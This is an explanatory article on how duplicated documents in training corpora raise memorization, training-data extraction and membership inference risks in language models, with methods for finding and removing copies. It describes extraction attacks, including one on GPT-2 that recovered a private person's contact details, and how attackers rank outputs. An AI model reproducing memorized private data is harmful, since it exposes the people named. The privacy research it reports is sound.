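# How duplicated training documents affect memorization, data extraction and privacy in language models

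## What duplicates, memorization and extraction are

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a collection of documents that now usually includes billions of web pages, plus books, code and scientific papers. Much of this text occurs more than once. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that when the Allen Institute for AI prepared the web data for its open model of the same name, 67% of the 38.7 billion documents that passed its first filters were surplus exact copies.

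A model is far more likely to reproduce text that occurred many times in its training data. The reproduced text may be harmless, such as a software licence, but it may also be somebody's home address or a page of a copyrighted novel. The usual remedy is deduplication, which means removing repeated text from the corpus before training, in most cases leaving one copy.

### Why repetition raises a passage's probability

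Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales would probably rank "time" highest (an example from Cooper and Grimmelmann's 2024 paper *The Files are in the Computer*). To generate text, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, while drawing at random according to the probabilities is called sampling.

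Training works on the same probabilities. At each step the training program takes a batch of real text, computes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and shifts the model's weights (the numbers that define it) so that those probabilities rise. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the quantity it tries to make small is the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

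Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a token after the tokens before it. The formula doesn't distinguish between learning English and memorizing one particular page. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model that had stored the right next token for every prefix in its training set would get the best possible score. Real models fall far short of that for most of their training data but come close for some of it.

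Each repeat of a passage pushes the weights in the same direction again, while updates on other text between repeats weaken the effect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured this on OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, by comparing a model trained on one copy of a document with a control model that had not seen it. The document's probability jumped immediately after training on the copy and then fell, with 68% of the peak effect left after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. When hundreds of copies of a passage are scattered through the data, the model will therefore often train on the next copy before the effect of the last one has faded.

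The copy count of a passage is the number of times it occurs in the training data. Each pass over the data repeats every copy. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Carlini and colleagues attacked in 2020, was trained on its data for about 12 passes, so a passage with a copy count of 10 entered training about 120 times. Counting documents instead of occurrences can badly understate this exposure. Carlini and colleagues recovered nine random-looking strings that each appeared in only one training document but occurred between 10 and 311 times within it.

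### Where the copies come from

A crawler that returns to a website every few months stores the unchanged pages again on each visit. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) processed 26 crawls of German university websites made between 2012 and 2025, and reduced 786 million extracted web pages to 111 million distinct texts. Some of the repeats arose within a single crawl, where mirrored pages at different addresses can return identical text. Collections of scanned print can also contain duplicates. The nineteenth-century Polish corpus in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) contained triple uploads of the same scan and newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued under several identifiers.

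Publishers also repeat each other and themselves. News agencies sell one story to many papers, and Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found pairs of articles that differed only in whether they opened with a town's name or with "(AP)". Templates also produce near-identical pages. A travel site in their data had generated pages that differed only in the airports, the dates and the number of weekly flights. Licences and automatic bot replies recur for legal or practical reasons. Boilerplate, the text a site repeats on every page, can be as short as the byline under all of one author's articles, an example from *Dolma* (2024). Lee and colleagues' most extreme case is a 61-word passage of wedding-design filler that occurred 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus whose makers had already deduplicated it.

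Email also repeats text through quoted messages, since a reply often includes the whole earlier thread. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (2026) notes that the publisher of one set of message and reply pairs from the archive of Enron, the collapsed American energy company, had to remove the quoted text.

The share of duplicates in a corpus depends heavily on the source, so a rate measured on one corpus is a poor guide to the rate in another. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) applied the same deduplication recipe to two collections from the same crawler. The recipe removed 22.4% of the documents from the Armenian collection and 0.9% from the Russian one.

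### Documents, passages and facts

"Duplicate" can mean three things, and a method that deals with one of them may do nothing about the others.

A duplicated document is a whole text that appears more than once, such as a news agency story printed in two newspapers. Exact duplicates match character for character or token for token. Near-duplicates, which some papers call fuzzy duplicates, differ by small edits, such as a new dateline or a few replaced words. Reformatted copies have the same content in different file types, layouts or languages, such as a web page and a scanned PDF of the same report.

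A duplicated passage is a stretch of text that recurs in otherwise unrelated documents. For example, the MIT licence appears in many software projects whose code is entirely different. Comparing whole documents would not match these projects, because the licence is too small a part of each. Finding it requires a search for repeated strings.

A duplicated fact is the same information in different wording. One page might read "Dr Keller moved her practice to 14 Mill Lane in May", and another "Since the spring, patients have found Anna Keller's surgery at number 14, Mill Lane". The longest phrase they share is the street name, so neither a document comparison nor a string search would connect them. But a model trained on both has been trained twice on where Dr Keller works.

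Lee and colleagues observe that people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote a common source. A long verbatim match is therefore very good evidence of copying. But most repetitions of a fact in a corpus are worded differently, so matching cannot detect them.

Most tools score near-duplicates by Jaccard similarity, the number of word sequences that two texts share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. A 500-word page in which no five-word sequence recurs has 496 such sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 491 of 501 distinct sequences and score 0.98. In a 20-word sentence, the same edit leaves 11 shared sequences out of 21, a score of 0.52. A threshold that suits long pages can therefore miss short texts that any reader would call the same.

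### What an attacker can gain

Memorization means that a model gives a training passage a much higher probability than comparable text outside its training data. Researchers have proposed many other definitions, which *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts into four families, but the comparison with unseen text is useful for judging a corpus because a good model predicts plenty of text it never trained on. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 the openings of passages from the Pile, a corpus it had not trained on, and it completed about 6% of them word for word, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. GPT-Neo, a model of similar size that did train on the Pile, completed 40%. A matched control is text used for this comparison that is of the same kind as the text under test and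 known to be absent from the training data.

Memorization can expose a secret even if the model never generates it. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities and knows the form of the secret, such as a sentence ending in a card number, can score many candidate numbers and pick the most probable one.

Extraction is getting a model to output memorized text by prompting it. The 2020 study generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, ranked them by how suspiciously probable they were, and checked 1,800 by hand. Of those, 604 contained verbatim training text, including one with a private individual's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. A model can also output memorized text in response to an ordinary request, which Cooper and Grimmelmann call regurgitation. Some memorized text can't feasibly be extracted. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper,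 Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that a passage can be far more probable than its matched controls and still be too improbable to appear in any feasible number of attempts.

In discoverable extraction, the standard test, the tester prompts the model with the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. For example, if the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the passage counts as extracted. The prompt and continuation are usually 50 tokens each, or about 25 English words. An attacker who already had the first half of a confidential letter could obtain the second half this way, but most attackers don't have such text. The test is therefore better suited to an auditor who has access to the corpus and wants an estimate closer to the worst case. That estimate is not an upper bound, because longer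 prompts extract more.

Membership inference reveals less than extraction. The attacker tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in the training data, so they must already have the text and learn only yes or no. This can still do harm when presence in the data is itself sensitive. For example, learning that a letter was in a corpus of psychiatric referrals reveals that its subject was a patient. Researchers score these attacks by AUC, which measures how well a test separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Membership inference also helps with extraction, since an attacker with thousands of outputs needs a way to tell which ones are real training text, as the ranking step in the GPT-2 attack did.

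A canary is an artificial passage that a developer plants in the training data a known number of times to measure memorization. Its secret is fake, so it is useless to an attacker. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*, with sentences such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, they ranked that sentence by probability against versions with every other possible number. The planted number came first, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Nothing in the language favours one random number over another, so only training can explain this lead. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses similar rankings to detect slight rises in a planted code's probability, even when the model never generates the code.

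### The arithmetic of fifty tokens

The probability that a model produces a given continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. For 50 tokens:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_{50}$$

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, work through the case in which every token has a probability of 0.90. The full 50-token continuation then has a probability of only $0.90^{50}$, or about 0.005, so it appears in roughly one attempt in 200. At 0.99 per token, the same formula gives about 60%.

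| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 70,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 |

Raising each token's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 is an increase of a tenth, but it makes a 50-token continuation more than 100 times as probable. Even adding 0.02 to the average log-probability per token, which raises each token's probability by about 2%, adds 1 to the total over 50 tokens and so multiplies the continuation's probability by $e$, or about 2.7. A few extra copies of a passage may raise each token's probability only a little, but these increases compound over the continuation. Longer continuations are less probable at the same per-token probability. At 0.90 per token, a 100-token continuation has a probability of only 0.0027%.

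Token probabilities vary more than this in real passages. Most tokens are easy to predict, but a few, such as a surname or the digits of a phone number, lower the probability of the whole passage. One such token can also cause a test that relies on greedy decoding to miss a passage the model could produce through sampling. In an example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), the model ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of the continuation, but second for the next one. Greedy decoding therefore chose a wrong token, and the passage counted as not extracted. With sampling, the full 50-token continuation had a probability of 16.2%, so a user could expect to see it after about six tries.

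### What a corpus builder has to find out

Anyone preparing a corpus has to ask how much risk its copies carry, which depends on how many there are and on the model that will train on them. They also have to ask whether software can find the copies, and the answer is different for an exact copy of a web page than for a scan of the same page. Finally, they have to ask whether removing the copies is enough, because deduplication does not remove a phone number that occurs only once or a dangerous procedure that forty pages each explain differently.

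## How much each extra copy raises the risk

Language models rarely reproduce text that appears once in their training data, but often reproduce text that appears hundreds of times. How fast the risk grows between those points depends on the model's size, how much other text it trains on, when the copies appear during training, and what the tester counts as a leak. Early work, including the canary experiments, showed that repetition increases memorization of particular passages. In 2022, two studies measured the relationship across whole training corpora, using the duplicates already in them. Later researchers inserted large numbers of passages and chose how many times each was repeated, which makes it much easier to tell whether repetition caused the memorization.

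### Unprompted generation

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often every 100-character string occurred in several models' training data. They then generated text from the models without a prompt and counted how often each string appeared in the output. The models were small by current standards, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

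On average, the models generated a string with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a string with one copy. A model that drew passages at random from its corpus would generate the 10-copy string only 10 times as often. The real models generated training strings far less often than such a model would, and the gap was largest for strings with a single copy. The pattern held for longer and shorter strings and for several sampling methods, although methods that favour probable tokens produced more training text at every copy count. The 345-million-parameter model also consistently regenerated more training text than the 117-million-parameter model.

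Kandpal and colleagues also tested how well three membership inference scores identify real training text among strings that the 345-million-parameter model generated. The AUC reached 0.90 for strings with many copies, but all three scores were close to chance for strings with one copy.

The researchers also set the scores so strictly that they wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the strings that were not in the training data. At that setting, the best score still caught 10% of the single-copy strings, 100 times the rate of random guessing, and up to 60% of highly duplicated ones. A person whose details occur once in a corpus is therefore much safer than one whose details occur often, but an attacker may still detect details that occur once, even when the AUC is near chance.

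### The cube law and its limits

Suppose that the number of times a string comes out, $G$, grows as some power $k$ of its copy count $d$. The thousandfold rise for 10 copies then fixes the exponent:

$$\frac{G(d)}{G(1)} = d^{k}, \qquad 10^{k} = 1000 \;\Rightarrow\; k = 3$$

Under this cube law, the model generates a string with two copies 8 times as often as a string with one, a string with three copies 27 times as often, and a string with five copies 125 times as often. Removing only some of the copies still helps, since removing one of ten cuts regeneration by 27% and removing five cuts it by 87.5%. But if a tool leaves two copies instead of one, the risk is eight times as high. These figures are averages over many strings, so they don't predict what will happen to any particular passage.

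Small increases in each token's probability compound over a passage, which helps explain such a steep rise. A 40-token passage becomes a thousand times more probable if each token becomes only about 19% more probable.

The cube law can't hold indefinitely, because no probability can exceed 100%. If a model had a 0.5% probability of completing a passage after training on one copy, and that probability grew with the cube of the copy count, it would be 4% after two copies, 32% after four and 108% after six.

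Unprompted generation has a lower ceiling, because generating a string more often than it occurs in real text raises the model's loss on everything else, which training discourages. Suppose a model generates single-copy strings at a millionth of their rate in the corpus. Under the cube law, it would generate strings with 1,000 copies at exactly their rate in the corpus, and beyond that point the generation rate would have to grow more slowly than the law predicts.

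Kandpal and colleagues' results give another reason for caution. Doubling the number of passes over the data doubles the model's exposure to every string, just as doubling the copies does. But it raised regeneration only about threefold at every copy count, an exponent of about 1.6, rather than eightfold.

One possible explanation is that an extra pass also doubles the training on everything else, so the string's share of training stays the same. Another is that the comparison of passes follows the same strings through training, while the comparison of copy counts uses different strings for one copy and for ten. If text that people copy ten times is also easier to learn, part of the thousandfold difference comes from the text itself.

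### Prompts from the training data

Carlini and colleagues measured discoverable extraction in the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile. A random sample of the Pile would have contained almost no highly duplicated text, so they drew 1,000 sequences for each narrow band of copy counts, up to about 900 copies. They prompted each model with all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence and used greedy decoding to generate the rest.

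The share of sequences extracted rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 400 copies to 800 adds about as much as going from 4 to 8, which means each extra copy matters less the more there already are. The share also rose log-linearly with model size and prompt length. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points, with an almost perfect fit across four sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

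Those percentages come from a sample deliberately chosen to include many duplicates, so they overstate how much of an ordinary corpus a model can reproduce. In a uniform sample of 1,000-token sequences, the largest model correctly completed the last 50 tokens in 7% of cases. GPT-2, which had not been trained on the Pile, did so in 2%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest model because of training.

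### When the text explains the curve

Both 2022 studies were observational, because the researchers studied copies that were already in the corpus. Simple text tends to recur and is also easier for a model to predict, so a curve across copy counts mixes the effects of repetition and simplicity.

When Carlini and colleagues repeated their memorization test on T5, a family of models that learns to fill in blanks, some sequences with more copies seemed to be memorized less. T5 completed at least 6.2% of the sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times but fewer than 5.1% of those that occurred 159 to 196 times, and chance could not explain the difference. The researchers found that the first group consisted mainly of whitespace.

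The same problem affects claims that a model memorized something after a single exposure. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Of the sampled sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, which comes to roughly 30 times over the whole run. The researchers read the other 6% by hand and sorted them into four types:

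| Type | Share | Why the sequence seemed memorized from few copies |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The prompt already contained the part that varies |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies differed in spacing, punctuation or wording, so the count missed them |
| Induction | 17% | The text continued a pattern, such as a numbered list |
| Composition | 8% | The text combined common phrases in a way the prompt made clear |

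In some of these cases, a version of the model saved before training reached the sequence could already complete it, so the model had not memorized it. In others, the true number of copies was higher than the measured number.

Huang and colleagues also tested single exposure. They took recent web text that Pythia had never seen, inserted a passage into one training batch, and continued training for 200 updates. With batches of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row. The number fell as batches grew, because each example contributes less to the update, and Pythia's real training used batches of 1,024. When the tokens in these passages were shuffled, recall stayed at about 5 tokens. Memorization therefore relies partly on what the model has already learned about language, which also explains why later versions of the same model memorized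 longer stretches from the same number of copies.

These experiments suggest that a model of this size is very unlikely to be able to recite an arbitrary page after one exposure. They provide little evidence about models a hundred times larger. They also test for long verbatim copying, which requires much stronger memorization than a slight rise in the text's probability.

Another observational study shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the text itself from the effect of repeating it. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split about 10,000 sequences into those that Pythia had memorized and those it had not, and scored how much of each sequence the model could reproduce. Among the memorized sequences, the score rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the repetition count went from 0 to 60. Among the unmemorized sequences, it stayed level up to 18 repetitions and then dropped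 from 0.18 to zero.

This result is compatible with a substantial effect of duplication, because Zhang and colleagues grouped the sequences by memorization, the outcome they wanted to explain. When extra copies push a sequence past the threshold for memorization, it joins the memorized group, and only the sequences that resisted memorization stay behind. The scores within each group can then stay flat or even fall as copies increase, even though repetition moves sequences from one group to the other.

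They also found that about 79% of the memorized sequences had low redundancy, meaning their prompts contained relatively varied and unpredictable tokens. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports nearly the opposite, that at low copy counts models memorize structurally simple text more readily than complex text. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), also describes a proposed law under which text with lower entropy (more predictable text) is easier to memorize. The studies measure simplicity differently, which may account for some of the conflict. Unless researchers control which texts recur, though, they can't tell how much of the measured rise in memorization is due to the extra copies.

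### Random copy counts

Assigning copy counts at random avoids this problem. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, encyclopedia articles, biographies, chat logs and test questions into the training data, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also trained matching models on the same corpora without the inserted texts. To keep the counts accurate, they searched the corpus for overlaps with the longer inserted texts and deleted 7,540 documents.

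Because chance alone decided which passages got 256 copies and which got none, the groups don't differ systematically in difficulty. Any consistent difference in a model's behavior on them comes from the copies. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, too little to damage the models' general ability.

The clearest numbers come from membership inference tests on passages from little-read books. These tests compare a model's loss on a passage with its loss on held-out passages. All three models below were trained on 500 billion tokens, but the last one's training data contained none of the inserted passages.

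| Copies | AUC, 1B model | AUC, 8B model | AUC, 8B model without the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The last column shows how far the score can differ from 0.5 by chance. A model that never trained on the passages still scored as high as 0.545, so the 8B model's 0.539 for a single copy is no evidence of memorization. At 16 copies its score is well above this range, and at 64 the separation is almost perfect. A more sensitive score, based mainly on the least expected tokens in a passage, reached 0.620 at four copies, compared with 0.493 for the model not trained on the passages.

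In the table, the 8B model at 16 copies scored the same as the 1B model at 64, so making the model about eight times larger had roughly the same effect as quadrupling the copies. This trade-off between size and copies was similar for the inserted biographies and somewhat steeper for test questions. A copy count that was safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for a larger successor trained on the same corpus.

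Even one copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the inserted question sets in the 8B and 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens. Choosing the right answer from a few options takes a much smaller shift in probability than reciting a passage.

### Dilution

To isolate the effect of corpus size, Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts the same number of times into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion. On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the 8B model trained on the larger corpus than in the one trained on the smaller, an effect they call dilution. Memorization depends on how often a passage occurs relative to the rest of the training data, as well as on how many times it occurs.

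This is probably because the model forgets a passage between copies. The shorter run took 48,000 updates and the longer one 238,500, so a passage with 16 copies came up about every 3,000 updates in the shorter run and about every 15,000 in the longer one. Based on the OLMo 2 measurements described earlier, roughly half of a copy's effect would remain after 3,000 updates and about a fifth after 15,000.

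A simple model shows what this does to the total. Suppose that every copy adds the same amount to a passage's log-probability, and that a share $s$ of the accumulated effect survives until the next copy. Just after each copy, the total approaches

$$1 + s + s^2 + s^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

times the effect of one copy. If half survives each gap, the total levels off at 2. If only a fifth survives, it levels off at 1.25, and if 95% survives, it reaches 20. Real forgetting slows down over time, so these totals are somewhat too low for widely spaced copies. Still, the formula shows why sixteen scattered copies can leave little more trace than one, and why closely spaced ones build on each other.

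Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this forgetting in Pythia. They simulated updates at saved points in training and measured whether each update moved the weights in a direction that made a given passage more or less probable. For memorized passages with more than five copies, updates from other training text tended to undo what the model had learned, and this effect grew as training went on, so these passages had to be repeated to stay memorized.

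They also found memorized passages with five copies or fewer, and on average the other updates had almost no effect on them. A model that has learned such a passage can keep it without further repetition. This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' finding that memorization from very few copies is usually an illusion. Some of the rare passages may have had near-duplicates that the counts missed, and each group had only 32 passages. Until the conflict is resolved, it would be unwise to assume that forgetting protects every rare passage.

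Dilution is also harder to achieve in practice than in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, who kept the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew fivefold. Developers who enlarge a web corpus by adding more crawls often add more copies of the same pages, and those who repeat the corpus to reach a larger token count multiply the copies of every passage. Neither method lowers a passage's share of the training data, because that requires adding new text.

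### Early and late copies

In another set of runs, Wei and colleagues trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts during a different half or quarter of training for each model. The model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The model that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that had seen the same copies spread over the whole run.

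In versions of the model saved during training, memorization of passages with 256 copies rose as the model trained on the copies, peaked after the last one, and then declined. Memorization had 36,000 more updates in which to fade when the copies came in the first quarter of training, but almost none when they came in the last quarter.

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training. This could help with text that a developer has identified and wants to keep, such as licensed books. It won't help with unnoticed duplicates, which will be scattered through the whole run. The result behind the recommendation also comes from the smaller model and the shorter run, and Eichin and colleagues found that larger models forget less. A model that fails to reproduce a text in a basic test may still retain some of it, since Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on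 what the models memorized.

Duplicates are a more immediate concern when a developer finishes training on a small, selected set of documents. The model will see the copies close together and near the end of training, so that set deserves the strictest check for duplicates.

### Long verbatim copies

Two other research teams planted book passages in training data to see when a model starts to recite them at length. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. The data included groups of 500 passages, each passage about 8,000 tokens long, that occurred between 1 and 128 times. The researchers prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of a passage.

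Below 8 copies, no model reproduced even the next 50 tokens exactly. At 32 copies, the 8B model reproduced 46 of the 500 passages for 8,000 tokens without an error. This rose to 131 passages at 64 copies and 248 at 128 copies. Even at 128 copies, the 3B model reproduced only three passages at this length, and the 1B model reproduced none. Tests on a small model can therefore underestimate how much a larger model trained on the same corpus memorizes.

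von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, drew a finer curve, with twelve groups of 2,810 book excerpts that occurred between 1 and 128 times. They balanced the groups so that a model which had never seen the excerpts found them all equally hard to predict, which removes the problem of simple text. With ordinary training on about 103 billion tokens, extraction from their 3-billion-parameter model grew roughly with the logarithm of the copy count and then levelled off.

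They trained a second model on the same data with fill-in-the-middle, a method common for coding models. It moves a random middle section of each document to the end, so that the model learns to fill a gap using the text on both sides. The gap was in a different place in each copy of an excerpt. Extraction from this model started lower than from the ordinary model but rose almost linearly with the number of copies, and at 128 copies it was higher for 32-token continuations. So the effect of even exact duplicates depends on how they are formatted during training.

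### Why the curves have different shapes

The studies disagree less than their curves suggest, because they count different things.

| Study | What counts as a leak | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | An exact 100-character string in unprompted text | Steeper than proportional, about 1,000 times at 10 copies |
| Carlini and colleagues | The exact next 50 tokens after a prompt from the data | Log-linear |
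| Xu and colleagues | An exact continuation of at least 50 tokens after a 50-token prompt | Nothing below 8 copies, then a steep rise in the 8B model |
| von Arx and Dieudonné | A probability of at least 0.1% for the next 32 tokens | Logarithmic, then flat |
| Wei and colleagues | A lower loss than on held-out passages | Near chance at 1 copy, near perfect at 64 in the 8B model |

If the average token probability in a 50-token passage rises from 0.80 to 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and finally 0.99 as copies accumulate, the probability of the whole passage grows about 21-fold at the first step, then 17-fold, 15-fold and 8-fold. Counting generated passages will therefore produce a steep curve that bends near the top. A test with a 0.1% cut-off for passage probability will miss the first two values and detect the other three. The loss falls a little at every step, so comparing losses across many passages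 can detect the change earliest. In their encyclopedia passages, Wei and colleagues could detect memorization from the loss at 4 copies, but exact reproduction only began to appear at 16.

When a test reports the share of passages extracted, the result also depends on how the passages differ. Each passage becomes extractable at its own copy count, depending on how hard its text is to memorize. If those copy counts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the share rises by about the same amount each time the number of copies doubles. This would produce Carlini and colleagues' log-linear curve even though the probability of extracting each passage rises steeply.

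The measured rate of memorization also depends on the matching rule and the prompt. For sequences with 100 copies, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data. Xu and colleagues found that recall was best when the prompt came from the start of a training sequence and fell sharply when it began slightly later. In their smaller models, longer prompts from the start worked worse than short ones, contrary to the 2022 result. A test that prompts only from the beginning will overstate how well the model recalls the rest of a document, and one that prompts only from the middle can miss well-memorized text.

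A developer setting a maximum copy count therefore has to decide first which kind of leak to prevent. Keeping each passage to fewer than eight copies would have prevented exact 50-token continuations in all three of Xu and colleagues' models, but an attacker could still have detected that a passage with four copies was probably in the training data of Hubble's 8B model.

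## How to find and remove copies

Comparing every document with every other one would find all the copies in a small collection, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair in a sample of 3 million web pages, which took five days on a 32-core machine. At that rate, comparing every pair among the 38.7 billion pages that *Olmo 3* had to deduplicate would take more than two million years.

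Corpus builders use methods that group likely copies without comparing every text with every other. They usually run the fastest method first so that the slower ones have less text to process.

### Hashing whole documents

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always produce the same number, so a program can find exact duplicates by sorting or grouping the numbers. Two different texts can produce the same number by accident, but a long hash makes this very unlikely. Among 38.7 billion different documents, a 64-bit hash would produce about 40 accidental matches, each of which could cause a unique document to be deleted. With a 128-bit hash, the expected number of accidental matches is about two in a billion billion.

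Changing one character in a document produces an unrelated hash, so builders first normalize the text by removing differences that a reader wouldn't notice. *CORTEX* (2026), a pipeline for organizing web corpora, converts characters to a standard Unicode form, evens out spaces and line breaks, and deletes invisible characters. A page that stores "fi" as one joined character will then match an otherwise identical page that stores it as two letters. CCNet, a pipeline that Meta used for its Llama models, also converts everything to lowercase, according to *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood et al., 2024). Builders need the normalized text only for the comparison, so they can keep the original in the corpus.

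The *CORTEX* software then divides the hashes into buckets by value. Identical texts always go into the same bucket, so a machine can process one bucket at a time without holding every hash in memory. The software keeps only the first document in file order from each set of identical documents.

Builders also have to decide how widely to search for copies. *Olmo 3* started from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Removing exact copies within each release cut the collection by 24%, and removing copies across releases cut it by another 43% of the original total. Deduplicating each release separately would have left in almost two thirds of the surplus copies.

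Hashing misses copies of a page that differ only in the date the site prints on them. It is still worth running before the slower methods because, although a near-duplicate search would also find exact copies, hashing removes them with a small fraction of the computation.

### Bloom filters for paragraphs

Hashing each paragraph separately can find boilerplate in documents that otherwise differ. However, a large corpus might have 100 billion paragraphs, and storing a 128-bit hash for each would take 1.6 terabytes of memory. A Bloom filter can reduce this to about 10 bits per paragraph, or 125 gigabytes, but it makes some errors.

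The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each map a paragraph to one position in the row. To record a paragraph, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To check a new paragraph, it looks up that paragraph's positions. If any of the bits is 0, the paragraph can't have occurred before. If they are all 1, the program treats the paragraph as a duplicate, although other paragraphs may have set those bits between them. This kind of error is a false positive, and its probability is approximately

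$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

for $n$ recorded paragraphs, $m$ bits and $k$ hash functions. With 10 bits per paragraph and seven hash functions, the rate is 0.8% once the filter holds as many paragraphs as the builder planned for. If the corpus turns out to be twice as large, the rate rises to 14%.

A Bloom filter sometimes mistakes unique text for a repeat, which leads the builder to remove it. The filter never misses an exact repeat, so its errors don't leave extra copies for the model to memorize.

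Khan and colleagues describe how several open corpora use these filters. Dolma's builders removed paragraphs that had already occurred word for word. Their tool can also split each paragraph into short word sequences and remove it if enough of them (by default, all) have occurred before. DataComp-LM, another open web corpus, uses an extended filter that handles documents and paragraphs in one pass. Checking word sequences is more tolerant of small changes, but the sequences may have come from many different documents, so a paragraph built from common phrases could look like a duplicate even though nobody copied it.

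The choice of what to hash can matter more than the filter. The makers of RealNews, a collection of web news articles, hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, according to Lee and colleagues. This check would miss two copies of an agency story with different datelines, and it would wrongly flag two different articles with the same first 100 characters. The makers of C4 hashed whole paragraphs, a method that misses a repeated passage if the rest of the paragraph differs. This may be why so many copies of the wedding-design passage survived.

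### Suffix arrays for repeated passages

To find passages that repeat anywhere, including in the middle of a paragraph, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents in a corpus into one sequence and built a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the sequence, and a suffix array lists all the starting positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. For the word "banana", it looks like this:

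| Suffix in alphabetical order | Starting position | Opening letters shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | – |
| ana | 4 | 1 |
| anana | 2 | 3 |
| banana | 1 | 0 |
| na | 5 | 0 |
| nana | 3 | 2 |

If a passage occurs twice, two suffixes begin with it, and sorting puts them next to each other. A program can find every repeat by reading down the list once and comparing neighbouring rows. With a minimum length of three letters, it would report that "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2. In a corpus, the program compares tokens instead of letters and uses a much longer minimum.

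Lee and colleagues set the minimum match length at 50 tokens. They measured how often passages of each length recurred and found that matches shorter than 10 tokens were common, as expected from ordinary phrases. They then read a sample of 25-token matches, found no accidental ones, and doubled that length for safety. When two documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens, they removed the passage from one and kept the rest of that document.

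They applied this method to four corpora and also searched them for near-duplicate documents with MinHash, described below.

| Corpus | Contents | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in repeated passages of 50 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | General web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

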